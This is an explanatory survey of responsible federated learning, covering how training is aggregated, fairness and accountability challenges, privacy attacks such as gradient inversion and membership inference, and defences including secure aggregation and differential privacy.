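# Responsible Federated Learning: Tracing Decisions, Handling Bias and Protecting Privacy

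## What is federated learning, and what would make it responsible?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held in many places, such as messages on millions of phones or scans in a handful of hospitals, without first copying the data into a single store. Each device or organisation that takes part, called a participant, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server an update, which is either the changed model or just the changes. The server combines the updates into a better shared model and sends it back to the participants. The participants and the server together make up the federation.

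Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's Gboard keyboard relies heavily on the method, and that Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". Organisations then took an interest, especially hospitals, which often cannot pool patient data. Deleting names does not solve the problem, because software can rebuild a patient's face from a CT or MRI scan, as *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) points out.

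Keeping the records where they are helps with privacy. However, fairness checks, explanations and audits have usually relied on one party being able to look at all the data, which is no longer possible.

### One round of training

A neural network is, in effect, a long list of numbers, its weights. Training means adjusting the weights bit by bit so that the model makes fewer errors on the records it sees. The standard way to do this across a federation is federated averaging, from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A round goes like this:

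1. The server picks a sample of the participants available. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current weights and a training program.
3. Each selected participant trains on its own records, often for several passes.
4. Each returns its new weights, and the server averages them, counting participants with more records more heavily.
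5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

Avent and colleagues say that a phone federation typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round, runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, and takes one to ten days in all.

The averaging step (aggregation) is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the weights that participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of records it holds, and $n$ for the total number of records. McMahan and colleagues print the sum over all participants, although only a sample reports in any one round. For the shares to add up to one, $n$ has to be the total for those that reported.

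Take a model with a single weight and two participants. The first has 100 records, and its training yields a weight of 0.8. The second has 300 records and arrives at 0.4. The server computes

(100/400) × 0.8 + (300/400) × 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

A plain average would have been 0.6. The shared model ends up three times as far from the small participant's answer as from the large one's.

This weighting follows from the goal that McMahan and colleagues set, which is to minimise the average error over all records as if they were pooled. Every record counts equally, so a participant with three times the records has three times the influence. But if the 100 records come from a clinic whose patients differ from everybody else's, the shared model may fit those patients worse even if nobody has made a mistake. Other weightings exist, such as the one Rieke and colleagues present, which weights each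 hospital by the number of training steps it ran.

McMahan and colleagues averaged two neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why everyone starts the round from the same weights in step 2.

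Federated averaging reduces communication compared with a baseline in which each participant computes and sends a single adjustment per round. McMahan and colleagues compared the two on next-word prediction, using 10 million public social-network posts grouped by author, with more than 500,000 authors as the participants. The baseline needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy, and federated averaging needed 35. Real participants' data usually differ, however, and the gain was smaller and less reliable when the data differed sharply. With digit images shuffled evenly among participants, the best setting cut the rounds needed for 99% accuracy from 626 to 18. When most participants held only two of the ten digits, the best setting cut them from 483 to 173, and some settings did worse than the baseline.

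### Phones, hospitals and banks

Federations of phones and federations of hospitals share an algorithm but differ in most other ways. Avent and colleagues call the first kind cross-device and the second cross-silo. A cross-device federation can draw on up to ten billion devices, but only a fraction are available at any moment, and its designers expect 5% or more of those in a round to drop out. The server has no lasting identifier for any device, and a given phone will probably take part only once in a training task. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 members, all of them named organisations with reliable connections that can join every round. This difference matters a lot for tracing a model's behaviour to its source, because a cross-silo federation could at least identify which hospital it came from.

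Federations also differ in how their data are divided. In a horizontal federation, the participants record the same features about different people. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two regional banks that keep the same kinds of record because they run the same business, but have few customers in common. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2023) describes pathology sites that run the same clinical tests on different patients. Phones form horizontal federations too. Federated averaging as described above assumes this arrangement, since every participant must train the same model on the same kind of input.

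In a vertical federation, the participants hold different features about the same people. Yang and colleagues give the example of a bank and an online retailer in the same city. The bank knows what residents earn and spend, the retailer knows what they browse and buy, and together they could predict purchases better than either could alone. The companies first match up their customers, then exchange intermediate results, usually encrypted, to train the model. Each ends up with only the part of the model that handles its own features, so they must cooperate again for every prediction. These predictions are hard to explain because both the companies' separate outputs and the way the system combines them are opaque. *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a 2025 review by Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, calls this a "double black box".

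### What the server's operator might do

McMahan and colleagues conceded from the start that participants still have to trust the server to some degree. An update contains less information than the raw records but can still reveal some of them, so it matters who receives it and what they do with it. Security researchers work with two standard assumptions about how the recipient will behave.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, sending everyone the right model and averaging correctly, but whoever controls it may keep every message it receives and study it for private information. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes this attacker as someone who can store and analyse data on the server but cannot put new code there.

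A malicious server is one whose operator, or an intruder, can change the protocol or the model to extract data. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) describes an attack in which the server sends different weights to different participants and exploits the differences in what they return.

A guarantee that holds against an honest-but-curious server may fail completely against a malicious one. Yang and colleagues note that horizontal systems typically assume honest participants and an honest-but-curious server. That seems reasonable for a few hospitals bound by an enforceable contract, which is roughly what Rieke and colleagues mean by a trusted federation. The assumption requires more trust from a phone owner, who has no such contract and cannot inspect the server. Participants can also misbehave, by studying the models they receive or by sending corrupted updates.

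Doubts about the server are part of the reason why Google's engineers changed their minds about what federated learning is. The definition that Avent and colleagues gave in 2019 turned on location. Each participant's raw data stay "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred", and only narrow updates travel. Daly and colleagues, a Google team that includes several authors of the older definition, proposed in 2024 to define the field by privacy principles instead. On their account a complete system lets participants keep "full control over their data", including which computations may use the data and how well those computations anonymise the results. Four principles lie behind this:

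- users can see and control what happens to their data;
- each party in the system learns as little as possible (data minimisation);
- released results reveal nothing unique to one person (anonymisation);
- users or outside auditors can verify all of these claims.

The definition of federated learning no longer depends on where the computation happens. This change also has a practical motive. Daly and colleagues put the limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters (weights), while large language models can have hundreds of billions. To get around this limit, they propose that phones upload encrypted data to a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. This would hardly count as federated learning under the 2019 definition, because the data leave the phone.

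The new definition better reflects what users care about, but it is also harder to check. It is fairly simple to check whether raw data left a phone, but much harder to check whether a distant machine ran only the approved program. The definition describes a goal that existing systems had not reached, and Daly and colleagues' comparison of past and present practice lists no progress on verifiability between 2017–2020 and 2021–2024.

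### What "responsible" adds

All four of Google's principles are about privacy. A federation could satisfy all of them and still produce a model that works worse for women than for men, or one whose errors nobody can explain. Broader lists of what makes AI trustworthy divide the subject differently. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Tariq, Serhani and colleagues, 2023) uses three headings: interpretability, fairness, and security with privacy. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, has a longer list, which is now under revision. Five ideas matter most for a federation, and problems with each arise at a different point.

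Privacy here means limiting what anyone can learn about a person from the updates, the finished model or its predictions. In a federation, updates go to a server and the model goes to every participant, perhaps also to the public, so restricting access to each hospital's database does not limit what the updates or the model reveal. Centralised practice, by contrast, relies on one custodian limiting exposure by controlling access to a single data store.

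Fairness can mean that a model treats different groups of people similarly, makes errors about them at similar rates, or works about equally well for each participant. The usual check is to sort all the records by sex or race and compare the errors, but in a federation nobody has all the records. Avent and colleagues add that the sensitive attributes are often missing, as with a keyboard that has no record of its user's race. A single hospital can check the model on its own patients, but it may have too few from a minority to tell a real difference in errors from chance.

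The other three are traceability, explainability and accountability, which people often confuse. Suppose six hospitals train a model to read chest X-rays. At one hospital, the model marks a patient's scan as clear, and months later a surgeon removes a tumour that was visible on that scan.

Traceability means being able to establish how a model was produced and used, including which version analysed a scan and which hospitals' updates most influenced that version's answer. Rieke and colleagues ask for logs of system events, access to data and changes to the training settings. A developer with all the data can keep one catalogue of where each record came from and what happened to it. In a federation, as Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues observe, participants may document this inconsistently, and they may join or leave during training.

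Explainability means showing what in the image led the model to call it clear, in terms a radiologist can follow and dispute. In federated learning, developers can't assume they will be able to open the data. Avent and colleagues note that experienced modellers routinely look at raw records to find outliers, work out why a model misclassifies something or spot bias. In a hospital federation, they can't look at the training images, and Rieke and colleagues say that individual failure cases can't be examined either, unless the members set up a secure way to view them.

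Accountability means that a person or institution has to show what they did, answer to the patient and put things right. The responsible party might be the hospital that used the model, the consortium that ran the server, or a hospital that supplied badly labelled scans. With a centralised model, an auditor can usually start with the one organisation that collected the data, trained the model and released it. A federation splits those jobs between organisations. Tariq and colleagues list three things to audit: the data behind each participant's model, those models, and the shared model built from them. The data stays with the participants. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues consider a comprehensive audit largely unfeasible and describe a narrower alternative, in which members can verify that the others carried out their assigned roles.

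Having one of the three does not give you the others. An explanation might show that the model ignored the area behind the collarbone, but not whose scans led it to do so. A trace might point to one hospital without showing whether it labelled its scans carelessly or just supplied most of them, like the participant with 300 records. Even with both, the patient could find that no one has a duty to respond.

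### The EU's seven requirements

The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues examined what makes each one hard for a federation to meet, and sorted the research into work already done, current trends and work that remains.

| EU requirement | Obstacles that Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues list for federations |
|---|---|
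| Human agency and oversight | Human review across many devices; users' understanding; predictions in vertical federations |
| Technical robustness and safety | Corrupted updates; participants who contribute nothing; inputs unlike the training data |
| Privacy and data governance | Attacks that infer private data; removing a participant's influence afterwards |
| Transparency | Explanations; causal models; models simple enough to read directly; records of where data came from |
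| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Differences between participants' data; differences between their devices and networks |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Communication costs; limited bandwidth |
| Accountability | Auditing the model; legal responsibility; records of where data came from |

Some of the EU's requirements become much narrower when applied to federated learning. The fairness requirement is about discrimination between people. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues mention minority groups, but the obstacles they name are uneven data and uneven hardware, and much of the research they cite on these aims at accuracy and efficiency. A federation could fix both and still have a model that discriminates. Well-being is narrowed even further, to the overhead of sending updates over a network. Records of where data came from appear under both transparency and accountability,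 which is reasonable because they serve both. NIST groups these properties differently, pairing "accountable and transparent" and keeping "explainable and interpretable" separate, so "transparent" federated learning can mean quite different things depending on the framework.

The research is also very uneven. Work on defending against corrupted updates and on handling data that differ between participants dates back to the early years of the field. But Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues knew of no research on human oversight of predictions in vertical federations, and they found no significant efforts to work out how to divide legal responsibility between the server and the participants.

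## What can model updates reveal about the people behind them?

An update is a long list of numbers that a participant calculates from its records. The numbers don't directly show a patient's age or diagnosis, but someone who knows the calculation can sometimes work backwards from them. Researchers call this gradient inversion when it reconstructs the records themselves. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries only to find out whether it was in the training data.

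### Why a gradient carries data

For each weight in the model, a gradient gives the rate at which the error would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If a participant takes only one step before sending the new weights, the server's operator can recover the gradient by dividing the change in the weights by the step size and reversing the sign, so sending weights instead of the gradient hides nothing.

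Now take one neuron in the model's first layer. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant called the bias, which gives $z = w \cdot x + b$. Let $d$ be the rate at which the error $L$ changes as $z$ goes up. Raising a weight slightly raises $z$ by that amount times the input, and raising the bias raises $z$ by exactly the same amount. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = d\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = d.$$

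The update contains both, and dividing the first by the second leaves $x$, the record.

Suppose a patient's record is x = (3, 5), for three hospital admissions and five medicines, and d = 0.2. The participant sends a weight gradient of 0.2 × (3, 5) = (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2. The operator divides the first by the second, (0.6/0.2, 1.0/0.2) = (3, 5), and recovers the record exactly.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this calculation for ReLU neurons, a very common type that outputs zero whenever $z$ is negative. Such a neuron reveals nothing about a record that leaves it at zero, because $d$ is then zero too.

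Participants usually average the gradient over a batch of records, and then the division gives only a mixture:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b} = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{d_j}{\sum_k d_k}.$$

If a second patient has x = (1, 9) and d = 0.6, the two patients' weight gradients sum to (1.2, 6.4) and their bias gradients to 0.8. (Averaging halves both, which doesn't affect the ratio.) Dividing the first sum by the second gives the operator (1.5, 8), which is a quarter of the first patient plus three quarters of the second and matches neither. The operator also doesn't know the proportions, and countless other pairs of patients would give the same answer. A real network has thousands of neurons, each producing its own mixture, which gives the operator more information. Most of the research on gradient inversion is about separating these mixtures.

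### Guessing the data until the gradients match

Most attacks on images use trial and error instead of division. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the shared model and computes the gradient it would have produced. The attacker then compares this with the gradient $g^*$ that the participant sent, changes the pixels slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this thousands of times. Formally, the attacker looks for

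$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\; D\big(\nabla_\theta L(x, y),\; g^*\big)$$

where $x$ is the guessed image, $y$ its guessed label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $D$ a measure of the difference between two gradients. The hope is that only the true image produces the true gradient.

Phong and colleagues showed that the gradients of shallow networks leak data, according to Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Zhu, Liu and Han then introduced the matching method in 2019, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Their public code attacked LeNet, a small, old image network. $D$ is often the squared distance between the gradients, as in Ren and Zhang's objective in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

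In 2020 Geiping and colleagues made two changes that improved the reconstructed images a lot. They used cosine similarity to compare only the directions of the two gradients, and they added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, since real photographs are mostly smooth. Their method worked on larger images and on ResNets, a family of much deeper networks. These demonstrations are the main reason people say federated learning leaks its training data.

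### Does it work on modern image models?

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025, since revised), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested how far these results apply to models that people would actually deploy. They assumed an honest-but-curious server whose operator sees each participant's update separately. In most tests they also gave the attacker nearly every other advantage: one image per update, a single training step, and the correct labels. They disabled dropout, a common source of randomness in training.

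Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using the average and spread of the current batch and also keep running averages. Participants often send these running averages along with the weights. With the usual settings, the new running average is 90% the old one and 10% the participant's batch. The operator sent out the old average, so it can calculate the batch's average as ten times the new value minus nine times the old. Matching the attack's guess to these exact figures also improved the reconstructions.

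The results depended on small details of the network. The attack recovered recognisable content from a version of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution, but nothing meaningful from one that differs only in normalising afterwards. Valadi and colleagues then attacked five newer classifiers, in their standard form, with ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and only partly. When they added a second image to the batch, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T leaked faint traces of colour, and MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 almost nothing. But when they adapted Swin-T and SwinV2-T to 32 × 32 images, both leaked fully.

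The researchers also ran what they believe is the first test on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture. The attack failed on all three detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) when participants computed their updates in normal training mode. It recovered faint but visible structure from YOLOv8-nano only when participants used fixed normalisation statistics, as a finished model does, which isn't how people train it.

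An attack might fail only because it is poorly designed, so Valadi and colleagues separately checked whether the gradients point towards the true image. They moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image, and at each point compared a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. If the gradients point towards the image, the step towards it should reduce the gradient mismatch most. In training mode, at least one random step did better 97% of the time for YOLOv8-nano, 88% for RetinaNet and 91% for DETR, so the gradients would have given an attacker starting from noise almost no guidance. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T (in the 32 × 32 versions), the step towards the image nearly always reduced the mismatch most, but the attack still failed, perhaps because many different images match the gradient about equally well.

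Valadi and colleagues conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to be able to reconstruct images in modern configurations, even with one image per update. This implies that the early demonstrations were real but depended on conditions that a well-built system would rarely meet. The evidence is fairly good but limited. Each setting was tested on a single target image, and the researchers judged success partly by eye because the standard similarity score barely separated recognisable pictures from useless ones.

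But the conclusion doesn't cover malicious servers or data other than images. It also excludes learned priors, where the attacker uses a model trained on similar pictures to fill in what the gradient lacks. One such attack, GradViT, has reconstructed 224 × 224 images from the gradients of vision transformers. Valadi and colleagues argue that in a privacy-sensitive federation, the server's operator may have no suitable pictures for training such a model. This seems doubtful for chest X-rays, because large public collections exist. Valadi and colleagues also warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable, so a hospital can't rely much on the result without testing its own model.

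### Exact recovery of tabular records

The Swedish hospital project that helped motivate the study used tables of patient data, not images. Tables seem safer at first because an attacker can't tell by looking whether the reconstructed data is accurate. A blurry face is still obviously a face, but a reconstructed row with an age of 46 and an income of $52,000 looks equally plausible whether it describes a real person or mixes data from three.

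Diana and colleagues removed this protection with an attack in which a malicious server chooses the weights it sends out and the participants train on them without checking. The attacker can't alter the model's structure and doesn't need a sample of similar data, only the range of each column.

A ReLU neuron is active only for records on one side of a boundary, so only those records contribute to its gradient. If two neurons have nearly the same boundary, nearly the same records contribute to both gradients. Subtracting one gradient, suitably scaled, from the other cancels everything except the contributions of records between the two boundaries. If only one record lies between them, the division from the worked example recovers it exactly.

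The attacker still has to know that a gap contains only one record. Diana and colleagues check this by comparing measurements of the same gap from successive rounds. The model changes between rounds, which changes the proportions in any mixture of records, so a gap with two records gives inconsistent measurements. Under mild mathematical assumptions, a successful check proves with probability one that each recovered record is real.

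Researchers tested this attack on California census records. The participant held 2,048 records and sent one update per round, computed on all of them at once. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12, with no false ones. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it a setting that a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds, that earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. The new attack also recovered whole sets of house-sale records and small photographs. On smartphone motion data, rounding errors kept it from recovering everything.

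The full recovery depends on single-step, full-batch updates. Federated averaging usually takes several steps per update, and the boundaries move as the participant trains. With several steps per update, the attack still recovered about 260 to 860 of 1,024 records after 30 rounds, depending on the batch size and the number of passes. But it also produced false records, so the certificate was no longer absolute.

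This doesn't contradict Valadi and colleagues, since their server follows the rules. Which result matters more for a federation depends mainly on whether its members have good reason to trust the server, but also on how often each member takes part. The attack needs the same records to come back round after round, which is normal for a hospital but unusual for a phone, unless the server keeps picking that phone. Participants might be able to catch the attack, because they can inspect the weights they receive, and Valadi and colleagues point to research in which manipulated models were detected. Diana and colleagues say their attack is harder to spot than earlier ones of this type, but they report no test against a detector.

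### Text

Gradient matching suits images better than text because an attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but can't gradually change one word into another. Attacks on text therefore developed later. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) explains that earlier text attacks could recover tokens (words or pieces of words) but had trouble putting them in order.

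Finding out which words someone used can be quite easy from a model update. A language model's first layer is a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. In models that keep this table separate from the one they use for output, training produces a gradient only in the rows for tokens that appear in the text, so those rows identify the tokens. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, identified 866 of 921 tokens this way, with no false positives. Such a list alone could give an employer or insurer information they should not have.

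*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) recovers whole passages using the same algebra as the one-neuron example. A language model turns each token into a vector, and the gradient of the next layer is a sum of these vectors multiplied by error signals. Each token's vector must therefore be a combination of the directions in the gradient. For models that generate text, the attacker searches one position at a time for a vector that fits, then picks the nearest real token.

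Kalikman and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server that sees one participant's gradient. They tested their attack on Gemma 3 4B, a fairly recent open model, with 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The reconstructions scored 98.8 out of 100 for overlap with the original tokens when there was one passage in the batch, and 92.2 when there were eight. DAGER, an earlier attack, scored 93.7 and 85.8, but fell to zero when they added even a little random noise to the gradient. At the highest noise level they tried, their own attack still scored 71.1 for one passage, though only 19.4 for eight. That noise was about a tenth of the level at which the model's accuracy began to suffer, so heavier noise, which they didn't test, might have stopped the attack with little loss of accuracy.

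The method also stops working once the batch contains about as many tokens as the model's vectors have entries (768 in a small model, 4,096 in a larger one). Combinations of the tokens' vectors can then produce any vector, so every word in the vocabulary fits. A few pages of text would be enough to reach that point.

Shrikanth and colleagues got past this ceiling in November 2026, and with a different attacker. Theirs is another participant, who follows the protocol and receives the shared model before and after each round, like everyone else. The difference between the two models gives the average gradient $G$. With $c$ participants in the round, the attacker subtracts their own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$ and has the average of everybody else's:

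$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.$$

The attack then builds likely sentences from the tokens it has found and keeps those whose gradients are consistent with $R$. It subtracts these gradients from $R$, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. When $R$ averaged the gradients of four participants with 32 short movie-review excerpts each, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 texts word for word. Repeating the subtraction brought the total to 100, again with no false recoveries.

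That is a small federation with very short texts. With 512 texts of at most eight tokens each, the attack recovered a little over 40%, and the share fell towards zero as the amount of text grew. Longer texts also weakened the checking step. On Enron emails cut off at 96 tokens, only two thirds of the sentences it accepted were real, so the paper's headline 100% precision applies to shorter texts. The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout, such as Pythia and GPT-J, which are several years old. Every level of added noise the researchers tried stopped it completely.

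Averaging model updates may protect participants less than is often claimed. It may hide each participant among thousands of phones, but in a federation of five law firms, one member might be able to read sentences from the others' files. Hiding the individual updates from the server wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs the average.

### Was this person in the training data?

All the attacks so far use the updates. Membership inference can work on the finished model, which may reach far more people and stay in use for years. Suppose a federation of HIV clinics trains and publishes a model. Someone who already has a colleague's medical details could try to find out whether those details were in the training data. If they were, that would reveal that the colleague is a patient at one of the clinics.

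The attack works because models usually predict the right answer with more confidence and a smaller error for records they trained on than for new ones. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) defines a version in which the attacker can only query the finished model and see its outputs, and knows how the federation trained it but not which participant held the record. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) contrasts this query-only attack with a white-box attack, which also uses the model's weights or gradients. A record the model has already learned should produce a small gradient, because there is little left to correct.

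*Res-MIA* (2026) shows that a model's answers alone can be enough to infer whether a record was in the training data. Its attack needs no extra models, and on an image classifier from a federation it did substantially better than earlier attacks that also needed none. A server or participant who watches the training has more information. *United We Defend* (2026) describes FedMIA, an attack that tracks how well the models fit a record over many rounds and uses the other participants' updates to estimate what to expect if the record was not in the data.

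*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) reports results from a 2025 NIST challenge. Four participants had trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from genetic data, which stood in for sensitive genomes. The attacker was the server, helped by one participant, and could query each participant's own model but not look inside it. It had to identify which participant, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. Bertoli's attack was correct for 53% of the records, compared with about 26% for guessing.

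An average like this can hide how exposed some people are. Bertoli knew which records from the participant who helped the server had been used in training. Among that participant's records, the attack identified all 13 used in training while wrongly flagging at most 3% of the others. With enough noise added during training, the attack identified none of the 13 at the same 3% limit, but a simulated federation using that much noise learned very little.

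These figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary federation. Each participant had fewer than about 100 records, each with 125,767 genetic variants, and trained for 100 passes, which makes memorisation likely. The attack also targeted the participants' separate models, and averaging those into a shared model should reduce the influence of any single record. But small numbers of patients and very detailed records are common in medical genetics, where membership can matter a great deal.

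### Which attacks need which conditions

| Attack | Who can carry it out | What the attacker needs | Where it fails or weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction by gradient matching (Valadi and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious server | One participant's update, usually from a single image; a vulnerable network design | Most modern networks in normal training; for Swin-T, a second image in the batch |
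| Certified recovery of tabular records (Diana and colleagues) | Malicious server | Control of the weights; a fully connected first layer; the same records over about a dozen rounds | Several training steps per update; participants who check the model |
| Text from one participant's update (Kalikman and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious server | An individual gradient from a small amount of text | Large batches, especially with added noise |
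| Text from the averaged update (Shrikanth and colleagues) | Another participant | The shared model before and after a round; few participants; short texts; certain model designs | Added noise; long texts; large federations |
| Membership, from participants' own models (Bertoli) | Server helped by one participant | The record in question; answers from each model; some records of known status | Strong noise; probably also less memorisation |
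| Membership, from updates over many rounds (*United We Defend*) | Server or participant | The record in question; a view of the training as it proceeds | Access to the finished model only |
| Membership, from the finished model (*Res-MIA*) | Anyone who can question the model | The record in question; the model's answers | Models that fit new records as well as old ones |

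## How do secure aggregation and differential privacy protect participants?

Many attacks on federated learning require access to an individual participant's update. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of many updates to the server. But the sum and the model the server builds from it are still exact, and either can reveal something about a person. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much one person's or one participant's data can change what the federation releases.

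### Masks that cancel out

In federated averaging, the server doesn't need to see any participant's individual update. If each participant multiplies its weights by its number of records and sends the result along with that number, the server can compute the weighted average from the totals of each. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol that lets a server learn such totals and nothing else.

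Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the pair adds it to their update and the other subtracts it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have the updates 5, 3 and 4. Ana and Ben share the mask 7, Ana and Carla share −2, and Ben and Carla share 4. Whoever comes first in the alphabet adds the mask:

- Ana sends 5 + 7 + (−2) = 10.
- Ben sends 3 − 7 + 4 = 0.
- Carla sends 4 − (−2) − 4 = 2.

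The server adds 10, 0 and 2 and gets 12, which is also the sum of 5, 3 and 4.

With masks this small, the server could still roughly estimate the updates. In the real protocol, the arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number, like the hours on a clock, and each mask is equally likely to be any number in the range. A masked update then looks like a random number, whatever the true update is.

A real update also has millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. Exchanging all these masks with every other participant would mean sending far too much data. Instead, each pair of participants agrees on a short secret seed, using a standard method that keeps the seed secret even if the server reads every message between them. Both then expand the seed into the same long list of masks.

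### When a phone drops out

If Carla's phone loses its connection before it sends anything, the masks no longer cancel. The server computes 10 + 0 = 10, but Ana's and Ben's updates sum to 8. The extra 2 comes from the masks they shared with Carla (−2 and 4).

To fix this, each participant first splits the secret key behind their masks into pieces and gives one to each of the others. Any group above a set size can rebuild the key from its pieces, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. When Carla drops out, the others send the server their pieces of her key, which it uses to work out the leftover masks and remove them.

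But Carla's phone might only be slow. If its message arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can remove them, 2 + (−2) + 4 = 4, and read Carla's update. A malicious server could cause this by falsely claiming that Carla had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant add a second mask of their own and split its seed into pieces too. The server can ask for the pieces of Carla's key if Carla dropped out, or the pieces of the second mask's seed if Carla didn't. Honest participants never hand over both, so one kind of mask always remains on Carla's update.

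A malicious server might still tell some participants that Carla left and others that Carla stayed, and collect both kinds of piece. The stronger version of the protocol adds a round in which participants sign the list of those who remain and check one another's signatures. It also needs a trustworthy directory of participants' public keys, because otherwise the server could invent participants.

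The protocol doesn't add much traffic. With 1,024 participants and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, it required 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unprotected. With 16,384 participants and updates of about 17 million numbers, it required 1.98 times as much. Delays are a bigger problem, because the protocol takes at least four rounds of messages and participants have to wait for each other between rounds.

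### One message per participant

If ten phones a second check in with the server, gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may have left by then (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024). The protocol in their paper, *Willow*, lets each phone send a single message whenever it is ready.

Each phone encrypts its update with a fresh key and sends the server the encrypted update and an encrypted copy of the key. The encryption preserves addition, so the server can add up the encrypted updates and decrypt the total with the sum of the keys. A small committee helps the server decrypt the sum of the keys, but never an individual key. Since the keys are short, the committee's work doesn't grow with the size of the model. With updates of 100,000 numbers, each phone uploaded less than 500 KB and the server needed about 0.4 seconds of computation per phone.

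In exchange, participants have to trust that most of the committee is honest and won't collude with the server. If the server may be malicious, committee members must also check that it counts each update at most once. Otherwise it could add Carla's update a thousand times, so that everyone else's updates barely affect the total.

That checking takes longer as more phones join. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of it with a short cryptographic proof that a checker can verify in under a second, even with eight million participants. Hafezi and colleagues also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof, so some caution about such new protocols seems wise. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) also requires only one message per participant, but uses a different method. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues,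 2026) reports that Google has used both Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol and Willow in its phone system.

Willow is a form of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the simplest version, every participant encrypts its whole update with the same public key, the server adds up the encrypted updates, and a group that jointly holds the private key decrypts the total. Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that encryption makes the updates larger, and that the key holders' communication grows with the size of the model. The key holders also need a way to check that the server has sent them a total and not one person's update. All these methods protect the individual updates, but none hides the total.

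### What the total still reveals

In Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, a participant first subtracts its own contribution from the total. In a federation of two hospitals, that subtraction alone gives each hospital the other's exact update.

A malicious server can also learn one participant's update even when the group appears large. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that simulates every participant except one and has the fake ones all send zero, so the total equals the real participant's update. The server could instead run the same calculation twice, once with a participant and once without. If the totals are 12 and 8, that participant's update was 4.

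Secure aggregation also does not protect against membership inference from the finished model. Preventing this requires limiting what the model can contain about any one person.

### The definition of differential privacy

Let $M$ be a training process that involves some randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

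$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Differential privacy requires that training with a person's data produce any given result with almost the same probability as training without it. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets how close these probabilities must be, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that $\delta$ is often less than one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

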